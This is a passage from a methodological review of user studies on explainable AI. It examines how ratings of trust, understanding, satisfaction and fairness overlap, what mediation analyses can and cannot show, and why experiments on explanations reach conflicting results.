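Anyone who agrees with the first statement will probably agree with the second, even if the researcher gives the two scores different names. The overlap between satisfaction and understanding is deliberate. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) quotes Hoffman's definition of satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they sufficiently understand the system.

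Overlap in what the scales measure can also produce an apparent effect. Three of the eight items on Hoffman's trust scale measure whether the app is predictable, whether it works quickly and whether people like using it. If an explanation raised each of these by half a point and did not change the other five, the trust score would rise by 3 × 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.19 points. Many of the reported gains in trust are about that size.

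Discriminant validity is evidence that a scale measures something different from related scales. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), an earlier paper on Hoffman's scales, reports a test of the satisfaction scale under this name, but the test instead checked whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of things such as cruise control. A scale that measured only how much people liked an explanation could also have passed this test.

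### How closely the answers agree

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) did test whether the scales in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* were distinct, and most failed the test. They showed 166 people two explanations of why a system had judged a product review to be genuine or fake. One was a short list of reasons written by a language model, and the other highlighted words in the review. People compared the two on six qualities, using a scale that ran from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other.

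They preferred the written reasons on all six scales. But their answers about satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, those about trust and understandability at 0.97, and those about trust and satisfaction at 0.95. Only cognitive load was largely separate, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35 with the other five. These correlations are corrected for inconsistency between the items on each scale, so they are higher than correlations between the raw scores would be.

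Researchers commonly treat a scale as distinct only if it shares more variation with its own items than with any other scale. The satisfaction scale did not meet this criterion, because it shared an average of 75% of its variation with its own items but 98% with understandability (0.99²). Naveed and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a person's general opinion influences their answer to every question. The six preferences for the written reasons are therefore not separate pieces of evidence in their favour.

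The format of the study probably increased the overlap. Someone who found the highlights baffling could easily choose the written reasons on every question without judging each quality separately. Cognitive load may also be less distinct than it appears, because the researchers had to reverse its scores, and reversed questions can make a scale look more separate than it is. The same may have happened with distrust.

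Ratings of a single system correlate less strongly. In the experiment with restaurant reviews, Schuff and colleagues found that trust correlated at 0.56 with perceived predictability and at 0.42 with SIPA, which covers transparency, understanding and prediction. They cite three earlier samples in which the correlation between SIPA and trust ranged from 0.55 to 0.84. The overlap between ratings evidently depends on the system, the people and the questions.

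Fairness also overlaps with trust. In the 2021 pilot study of loan decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues found that ratings of the lender's trustworthiness correlated at 0.78 with ratings of procedural fairness and at 0.72 with ratings of informational fairness. The two kinds of fairness correlated less strongly with each other, at 0.47, although most reviews put them under one heading. People with higher AI literacy also gave higher ratings on all three measures, possibly because a generally favourable attitude to AI affected every answer. These figures are rough because the study had only 58 participants.

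### How reviews divide the field

Reviewers categorize the measures differently. Rong and colleagues use four categories: trust, understanding, usability, and how well people and AI perform together. Kim and colleagues reviewed 73 papers and list 30 components of a good explanation. Eleven concern the explanation itself, 17 concern people's experience of working with the system, and two concern performance.

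| Haque and colleagues | Rong and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust | Six components, including the system's competence, honesty and predictability |
| Transparency | No category | One component |
| Understandability | Understanding | Several components, for the explanation, the system and the interaction |
| Usability | Usability, including workload and satisfaction | Several components, including ease of use and mental effort |
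| Fairness | Part of usability | No component |

Rong and colleagues put perceived fairness under usability because they treat it as part of detecting a system's undesired behaviour. They write that each measure usually fits only one of their categories, but their definition of trust includes being comfortable with understanding and using a system. Kim and colleagues are more doubtful about the boundaries and describe the field as having many "partially overlapping constructs". Fairness may be missing from their list because they searched for abstracts containing words such as "trust" or "understandable", but not "fair".

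*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) uses another division, into people's perceptions of AI, their experience of the interaction, and the task. These schemes are all valid ways of sorting papers, but the same experiment can count as evidence for different effects depending on the scheme. Dodge and colleagues' experiment, in which people rated biased and corrected predictions about defendants, would be a fairness study under Haque's scheme and a usability study under Rong's, and it has no obvious place in Kim's list.

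How a review categorizes studies also affects its conclusions. Rong and colleagues report mixed effects on usability, but their usability category includes studies in which explanations failed to make systems seem fairer. A reader could mistake these studies for evidence that explanations don't make software easier to use.

Studies would need to agree on measures as well as names for their results to be comparable. Only 19 of the 73 papers in Kim's review used a questionnaire or framework that appeared in at least one other paper. Four used Hoffman's satisfaction scale, but three of these changed the number of items or the rating scale, and the fourth didn't report which items it used.

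### What a mediation analysis calculates

Researchers often accept that two ratings are related and try to work out how one leads to the other. In mediation, a treatment affects an outcome by changing something else first. For example, an explanation might improve a loan officer's understanding of a scoring system, which might then increase her trust.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested this sequence with charts from seven AI systems, which performed tasks such as estimating credit risk or finding faulty circuit boards. Its 128 participants saw every chart with and without a language model's explanation, in random order. Each time, they rated one statement about understanding the model and one about trusting its prediction. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26.

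The mediation analysis has three steps, which use slightly more precise figures:

1. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points on average.
2. People whose understanding rating rose by one point more than other people's tended to have a trust rating that rose by 0.682 points more.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.351 × 0.682 = 0.239 points of extra trust, which is the indirect effect, the part that runs through understanding.

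The total effect on trust was 0.255 points, and the indirect effect through understanding accounts for about 94% of it. The remaining 0.016 points, called the direct effect, could easily be zero. The 95% interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.115 to 0.380. Results were similar in an earlier sample of 63 people who read text by an older model, where the indirect effect was 0.254 of a total of 0.299 points.

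The percentage of the effect explained by understanding can exceed 100%, so it isn't an ordinary share. Among the 75 people who passed every attention check, the indirect effect through understanding was 0.287 points, which was larger than the total effect of 0.269 because the direct effect was slightly negative.

### Why this doesn't show that understanding causes trust

The experiment is good evidence that the text raised both ratings, because the researchers controlled who saw it and when. But they didn't control how well people felt they understood the charts, so the 0.682 in the second step is only an association between two opinions that people gave at the same time.

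A general impression could produce the same result. Suppose the text only makes people like what they see more, by 0.35 points, and each extra point of liking raises their understanding rating by one point and their trust rating by 0.7. Understanding would then rise by 0.35 and trust by about 0.25. A mediation analysis would attribute the whole gain in trust to understanding, even though understanding has no effect on trust in this example.

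One text makes this possibility more plausible. It accompanied a heat map of a circuit board and stated that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the system works. Yet this text raised perceived understanding the most of the seven texts, by 0.53 points. Some of the rise may be because the heat map was one of the hardest charts to understand without help.

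The order of the steps is an assumption too. Someone who trusts a system may feel less need to look for gaps in their understanding. If trust came first, roughly 0.22 of the 0.35-point rise in understanding would run through trust, based on the study's published figures. The original order leaves less of the effect unexplained, but that could simply be because the understanding rating reflects people's general impression more closely than the trust rating does.

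According to the paper, the analysis can't establish a cause by itself, and the text may have created only an illusion of understanding. The study didn't test what people knew, so it can't distinguish real understanding from the illusion of it.

### Surveys that link more of the effects

Shin (2021) fitted a larger model of the same kind in a study of news recommendations, *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*. Causability is how far an explanation gives users a meaningful account of what caused a result. In Shin's model, causability comes before explainability, and both are linked to trust. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of research on perceived fairness, cites Shin for the finding that explanations significantly increased perceived fairness.

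Models like this can show which opinions go together. But when the same people give all the ratings, the direction of the arrows between them comes from the researcher's theory. A reader who already thinks a news service is fair may rate its explanations more generously, and a model with the arrow running from fairness to explanations might fit the answers just as well.

### Evidence that the effects come apart

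The ratings seem to measure more than one overall impression, because an explanation can change one rating without changing another. In Hunsicker's experiment with job applicants, charts raised perceived understanding but did not change trust. The admissions interfaces tested by Cheng and colleagues helped people understand the algorithm but did not make them trust it more. The "why?" link in Cramer's art recommender raised perceived transparency but did not significantly increase trust.

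*Can AI Help Explain AI?* provides some evidence against the idea that the effects all reflect a single impression. The added text increased trust more among people with higher education, but education made no difference to the gain in perceived understanding. If trust rose only because perceived understanding did, the more educated participants should have gained more perceived understanding as well. This was one of several exploratory comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

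In the experiment by Schuff and colleagues, heat maps were associated with higher perceived predictability but lower trust than bar charts. The two ratings may not have moved in opposite directions, though, because the researchers adjusted each rating for the other. Suppose heat maps raised perceived predictability by a point and didn't change trust. People who saw heat maps would then trust the program less than people who saw bar charts and found it equally predictable, so the adjusted figures would show a fall in trust that never happened. Still, the two ratings can't have changed in the same way.

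Greater transparency also doesn't always make an algorithm seem fairer. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* cites a 2018 study in which transparency made an algorithm seem fairer and a 2020 study in which different degrees of transparency made no significant difference to perceived fairness.

The clearest separation is between ratings and other measures. People can feel they understand a system yet fail a test on it, and in Buçinca's experiment the designs that reduced overreliance most got the lowest ratings. These results show that a favourable impression isn't the same as knowledge or good judgement, but they don't show that ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding are distinct from one another.

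### What would show that two effects are distinct

A convincing study would change each effect without changing the other. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers either a weak or a good scoring system, with or without reasons for each score, and gets these invented ratings from 1 to 5:

| | Perceived understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weak system, no reasons | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Weak system, with reasons | 3.6 | 2.8 |
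| Good system, no reasons | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Good system, with reasons | 3.6 | 3.4 |

If a system's reasons changed only users' understanding and its quality changed only their trust, a single overall impression couldn't explain both effects. Hunsicker's experiment came close to this pattern, because charts raised perceived understanding and accurate scores raised trust. It would match fully only if accuracy also left perceived understanding unchanged. That may be hard to achieve, because inaccuracy also made Papenmeier's system seem less predictable.

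The bank would also have to test whether the two changes differ in size. Suppose reasons raise understanding by 0.30 points, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.55, and trust by 0.20 points, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.45. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the two estimates are close, so the experiment gives little reason to think the effects differ. Several of the studies in which one rating rose and another didn't are open to the same objection.

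Researchers who want to compare trust with perceived understanding should make sure, before the experiment starts, that the trust scale doesn't ask about predictability. They should then check that a two-factor model fits the answers clearly better than a one-factor model, and that each scale shares more variation with its own items than with the other scale. It would also help to ask about trust and understanding at different times, or to measure one of them by a test or by behaviour, so that people's mood when filling in the form can't affect both.

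To show that understanding leads to trust, the bank could teach half of its officers how the scoring system works and test them to confirm that they learned it. It would need to do this with both a sound system and one with a serious fault. If trust depends on real understanding, the lesson should raise trust in the sound system and lower it in the faulty one. If trust rises in both, the lesson has probably just given the officers a better impression of the systems.

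## Why do studies of the same effect disagree?

Studies of the same effect disagree mostly because they compare explanations with different alternatives, use different systems and participants, and measure different things under the same name. Many are also too small to detect an effect reliably, so some apparent conflicts are due only to chance.

### Counting the results of 97 papers

Rong and colleagues searched five years of papers from nine leading conferences. For each outcome, they listed the papers in which explanations helped, compared with having none, and the papers in which they didn't. Their notes on each paper also make it possible to separate negative results from null or mixed ones:

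| Outcome | Positive | Null or mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Perceived understanding | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Objective understanding | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Usability, apart from fairness | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Perceived fairness | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Performance with the system's help | 8 | 3 | 0 |

A paper that tested several explanations can appear in more than one column. The survey lists one paper on performance twice, with its authors in a different order each time, but the table counts it once.

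The results on trust are evenly split, and the fairness row includes only three papers. One of them, by Binns and colleagues, seems to have compared styles of explanation only with one another.

The number of studies that find a positive effect on trust depends on how trust is defined. In their text, Rong and colleagues put eight papers on the positive side and six on the other. The eight include an experiment on explained medical suggestions, which their table lists as mixed because people followed the advice more but didn't rate their trust higher. The result isn't mixed if following advice is treated as reliance, a separate outcome from trust.

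Counting significant results also exaggerates disagreement. Suppose explanations raise trust by 0.3 standard deviations in every study. With 50 people in each of two groups, only about a third of the studies would find a significant rise, and with 100 per group just over half would. The rest would count as null results, even though every study measured the same effect.

Just over 55% of the papers used a between-subjects design, about 30% a within-subjects design and about 15% a mixture. Between-subjects experiments whose participants needed no special expertise had about 350 people on average, ranging from about 30 to 1,250. Within-subjects experiments had up to 740 people, though one had 14 medical professionals and another had five radiologists.

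A study's result can depend on whether each person sees one version or several. If 50 people rate both versions and their two ratings correlate at 0.5, the experiment has about a 55% chance of detecting the same rise of 0.3, with half as many people as the two-group experiment. Seeing more than one version also encourages people to compare them. This may be why the style of explanation mattered more in Binns and colleagues' second experiment, where people saw several styles, than in their first.

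### What researchers compare explanations with

A group that gets explained advice can outperform a group with no AI system simply because the advice is good. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) compared people working alone, with AI advice, and with explained advice. On average, people did better with explained advice than on their own, but no better than with advice without explanations. Haag later found a very small benefit from adding explanations, and larger benefits in studies with a higher risk of bias.

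Single experiments show the same pattern. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had people choose between two answers using real-world data. The system's predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Rong and colleagues mention this null result in their text but leave it out of their table.

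In a hypothetical experiment, a bank divides 400 loan officers into four equal groups. Everyone judges the same 20 past applications with advice from an AI system, which is correct for 15 of them. One group gets an uninformative explanation with each piece of advice, such as "our algorithm has assessed this application".

| | No AI | Advice alone | Advice, empty reason | Advice, real reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
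| Correct when the advice was right | 60% | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 60% | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| Correct overall | 60% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Trust (1–7) | not asked | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

A researcher who compares the last group with the officers who had no AI can report that explanations help, because accuracy was 14 points higher. Compared with advice alone, explanations had no effect on accuracy. A researcher who looks only at the five applications with wrong advice would find that explanations lowered accuracy from 50% to 38%. Trust was half a point higher than with advice alone, but no higher than with an empty reason.

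The right comparison depends on what the bank is deciding. If it is considering buying the whole system, it should compare explained advice with no AI. If its officers already get the advice, it should compare advice with and without reasons. The results for cases where the AI's advice was wrong matter most if a wrong decision loses the bank far more than a right one earns.

Few studies include a placebo, or empty explanation, as a control. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert showed 37 adolescents on a mathematics website real explanations, placebo explanations or none. Rong and colleagues count comparisons with placebo explanations together with comparisons with no explanation, although the two test different things. They also warn that most experimenters don't check whether their explanations reflect the model. Without that check, a study of explanations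 meant to be real may also be measuring a placebo effect.

Some experiments compare explanations only with one another. Rong and colleagues point out that one explanation will always rank best, even if none is better than giving no explanation.

### Predicting a system or deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two common kinds of experiment give the same answer, those in which people predict what a system will do and those in which they make decisions with its help.

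Both experiments used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The system was wrong about six of them. It showed four other plates it had identified as similar for half of the photographs, and listed the main ingredients it had recognised for the rest. Its mistakes were visible in both kinds of explanation, such as when it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

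In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and predicted what the system would decide. In the decision experiment, people judged the fat content themselves. Of the 102 people included in the analysis of that experiment, 65 saw the system's answer with explanations, 19 saw the answer alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the system** | | |
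| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding with its help** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar plates when they had to predict the system's output, but favored ingredient lists on both measures when they had to make decisions. A developer who ran only the prediction experiment would have chosen the version that people liked less in use. Prediction scores were equal for both versions, so they did not indicate that the two would differ.

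In the decision experiment, people also caught fewer of the system's mistakes with the version they preferred. They caught 48% with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar plates. When the system was right, they did three points better with ingredient lists, but that difference could easily be chance.

Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal. People who have to predict what a system will do must study its explanations, and participants who did this found the ingredient lists more demanding. People who only decide about a meal can skip the explanation and accept the answer, so a demanding explanation takes them no extra effort and may make the system look more competent.

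A follow-up supports this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, thought aloud while doing the decision task. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction experiment, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a standard way to test software, may give misleading results about explanations that people would otherwise skim.

The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. But the two experiments differed in more than the task. The decision experiment paid $5 instead of $2, and its explanations also stated the system's answer. Both experiments measured trust with a single question, so the results don't show that a tested questionnaire would have been equally misleading.

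The decision experiment also shows that the size of an effect depends on the control. People were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with advice alone and 74% with explained advice, so explained advice improved accuracy by 28 points compared with no AI but by only six compared with advice alone. Even with explained advice, people did no better than the system on its own, which was right 75% of the time. The evidence for the six-point gain is weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the analysis seems to treat every answer as independent, although only 19 people saw advice alone.

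### The system's accuracy and the task

Which explanation works best can depend on how often the system is wrong. If people kept the success rates they had in the decision experiment, both when the system was right and when it was wrong, the two kinds of explanation would do equally well with a system that was 83% accurate. With a 75% accurate system, people shown similar plates would decide correctly 74.3% of the time, and people shown ingredient lists 72.8%. With a 95% accurate system, the rates would be 77.3% with similar plates and 79.4% with ingredient lists. Two research groups that tested systems of different accuracy could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same explanations, even if their participants behaved identically.

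When a system makes its mistakes also affects the results. Rong and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first used its explanations less than people who saw its strengths first. Buçinca and colleagues controlled for this by putting the errors at the same positions for every participant, but other researchers may put them elsewhere.

The same study design can produce different results on different tasks. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared interactive explanations with static ones for judging short biographies and for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. People found interactive explanations more useful than static ones for predicting reoffending, but not for judging biographies. Help from the system improved their decisions about biographies, but no type of explanation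 made their predictions about reoffending better or worse.

An explanation can help only if it adds something that people don't already get from the case and the AI's advice. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and the other on judging whether reviews were positive. It estimates both how much people could have gained from the best possible use of the explanations and how much they did gain. The tasks differed substantially in what explanations could add, which helps to explain why the results differed. A null result could mean that the explanations added little useful information or that people failed to use it, and average accuracy doesn't show which.

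How real the situation feels may also matter. Rong and colleagues describe a study of self-driving cars in which explanations raised trust in a simulation but not with footage of real roads. Nobody could get hurt in either version, so the study can't show what passengers would feel in a moving car. Money can also make a task matter more to participants. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance more when correct answers paid better. Buçinca's participants had little at stake, since they got a fixed fee and would not have to eat the meals.

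### Crowdworkers, professionals and time

Explanations can affect novices and experts differently. Rong and colleagues cite a 2021 study of people working with machines in which explanations improved novices' performance and worsened experts'. In a 2019 question-answering study, novices benefited from feature attributions and experts from examples. The average effect across a group of novices and experts could be close to zero even if the explanations made a large difference to everyone.

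In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people judged loan applications with two AI systems, one better than the other. Average trust was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones, a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. Explanations influenced novices most, while experts' trust reflected how good each system was. The difference may be unusually large partly because the trust score also covered how predictable, accurate and efficient people found the systems.

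Professionals are hard to recruit, so studies of them are usually small. If an experiment with 300 crowdworkers finds an effect and one with 14 doctors doesn't, the results don't show whether the doctors responded differently or their study was too small to detect the effect.

Some researchers deal with the recruitment problem by testing people who lack the relevant knowledge. For this reason, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues rejected 18 of the 274 healthcare papers they examined closely. They give the example of people with no medical background working on breast cancer predictions. Such a study might show whether a chart is readable, but not whether it helps a doctor.

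Most experiments are also very short. Buçinca's sessions averaged seven minutes for the prediction task and ten for the decision task. A loan officer who uses a system for a year might learn which explanations signal a mistake, or might stop reading them by the second week. Rong and colleagues list the difference between single and repeated use as an open question, so it is unclear which is more common. A positive result from one session and a null result after months of use could both be correct.

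### Home-made questions and altered scales

Many researchers write their own questions. Rong and colleagues list 12 papers with home-made measures of trust, at least seven of which treated trust as a single rating. Only three papers used the Jian scale. The 2025 review by Mangold and colleagues shows how rarely researchers use validated questionnaires for other outcomes as well:

| What the questionnaire measured | Questionnaires | Validated, at least partly |
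|---|---|---|
| Trust | 28 | 4 |
| Understandability | 18 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the system | 16 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the explanation | 17 | 1 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 15 | 1 |
| Transparency | 7 | 0 |

That is 16 out of 101. The review covers 65 studies published by the end of 2023, so the figures don't show whether practice has improved since. They may also make practice look better than it is, because Mangold and colleagues left out papers that didn't make clear what they had measured.

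Studies can disagree even when they use longer questionnaires, if the parts of those questionnaires measure different things. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) tested a chart that showed adolescents how their choices affected the exercises a mathematics website recommended. Trust rose both on a single question and on a score with several parts. The part that rose most was transparency, which other researchers would report as a separate effect.

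Even a tested scale can change between studies. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a German version of a trust scale, adapted its items to explanations and lost one to a technical error. The scale's alpha was 0.73 for trust but 0.68 for distrust, slightly below the usual minimum of 0.7.

Low reliability by itself changes a result only modestly. Random error in the answers multiplies a standardised mean difference by the square root of the reliability, so a true difference of 0.30 would appear as about 0.26 on a scale with a reliability of 0.73, and as 0.29 on one with 0.95. Changing what the questions are about can distort the result much more, and alpha won't detect the change. The 2025 study reports what it changed, so readers can take that into account.

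### How few papers test their claims on people

Most papers on explainable AI don't test explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had terms in their title or abstract that suggested such a test, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported one.

The true share is almost certainly higher. The search terms included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but not "user study" or "participants". Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 82 suitable user studies in healthcare alone. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested explanations with users. They note that even if their own search was off by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. The exact share is uncertain, but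 most claims are clearly untested.

The tests that do exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Many used only a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was explainable, or compared the explanation with an obviously worse one that had grammatical or logical errors. Such tests favour the new method, so they add positive results to the literature without showing that the method would help anyone.

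### What a study should report

Suppose a paper reports only that explanations had "no significant effect on trust (p = 0.19)". A reviewer would count this as a null result. But if the paper also reports that trust averaged 4.7 among 52 people with explanations (standard deviation 1.1) and 4.4 among 49 people without them (standard deviation 1.2), a reader can calculate a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.26, with a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.65. Another experiment with a significant SMD of 0.40 would not contradict this result, because 0.40 is within that interval.

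Researchers should therefore give the size, average and standard deviation of every group for every outcome, including those that didn't change. Other researchers also need to know:

- what the control group saw, with an example of each screen
- how often the system was right, and how often people were right without it
- people's results for right and wrong advice separately
- whether the explanations accurately described the model
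- the full wording of the questions and any changes to a published scale
- who took part, what they were paid, how long they spent, and whom the researchers excluded and why

Rong and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their hypotheses, outcomes, sample size and rules for excluding participants before they collect data. Otherwise, someone with the bank's results above could choose a conclusion and then find the comparison that supports it.

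Some recent studies already follow parts of this advice. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) prints all seven of its trust items with the results for each, so other researchers can check whether a change in the total came from trust or from something like predictability. It also used a power analysis, which calculates how many people an experiment needs to detect an effect of a given size, but with 34 participants it could still easily miss an effect of 0.2 or 0.3.

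*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI for detecting skin cancer, chose a trust scale for its psychometric quality. The study also measured participants' knowledge of AI and their general tendency to trust AI before they learned about the system, and compared their later ratings with the system's actual performance. Other researchers can use this information to check whether a different result came from the explanations, the participants or the system's accuracy.
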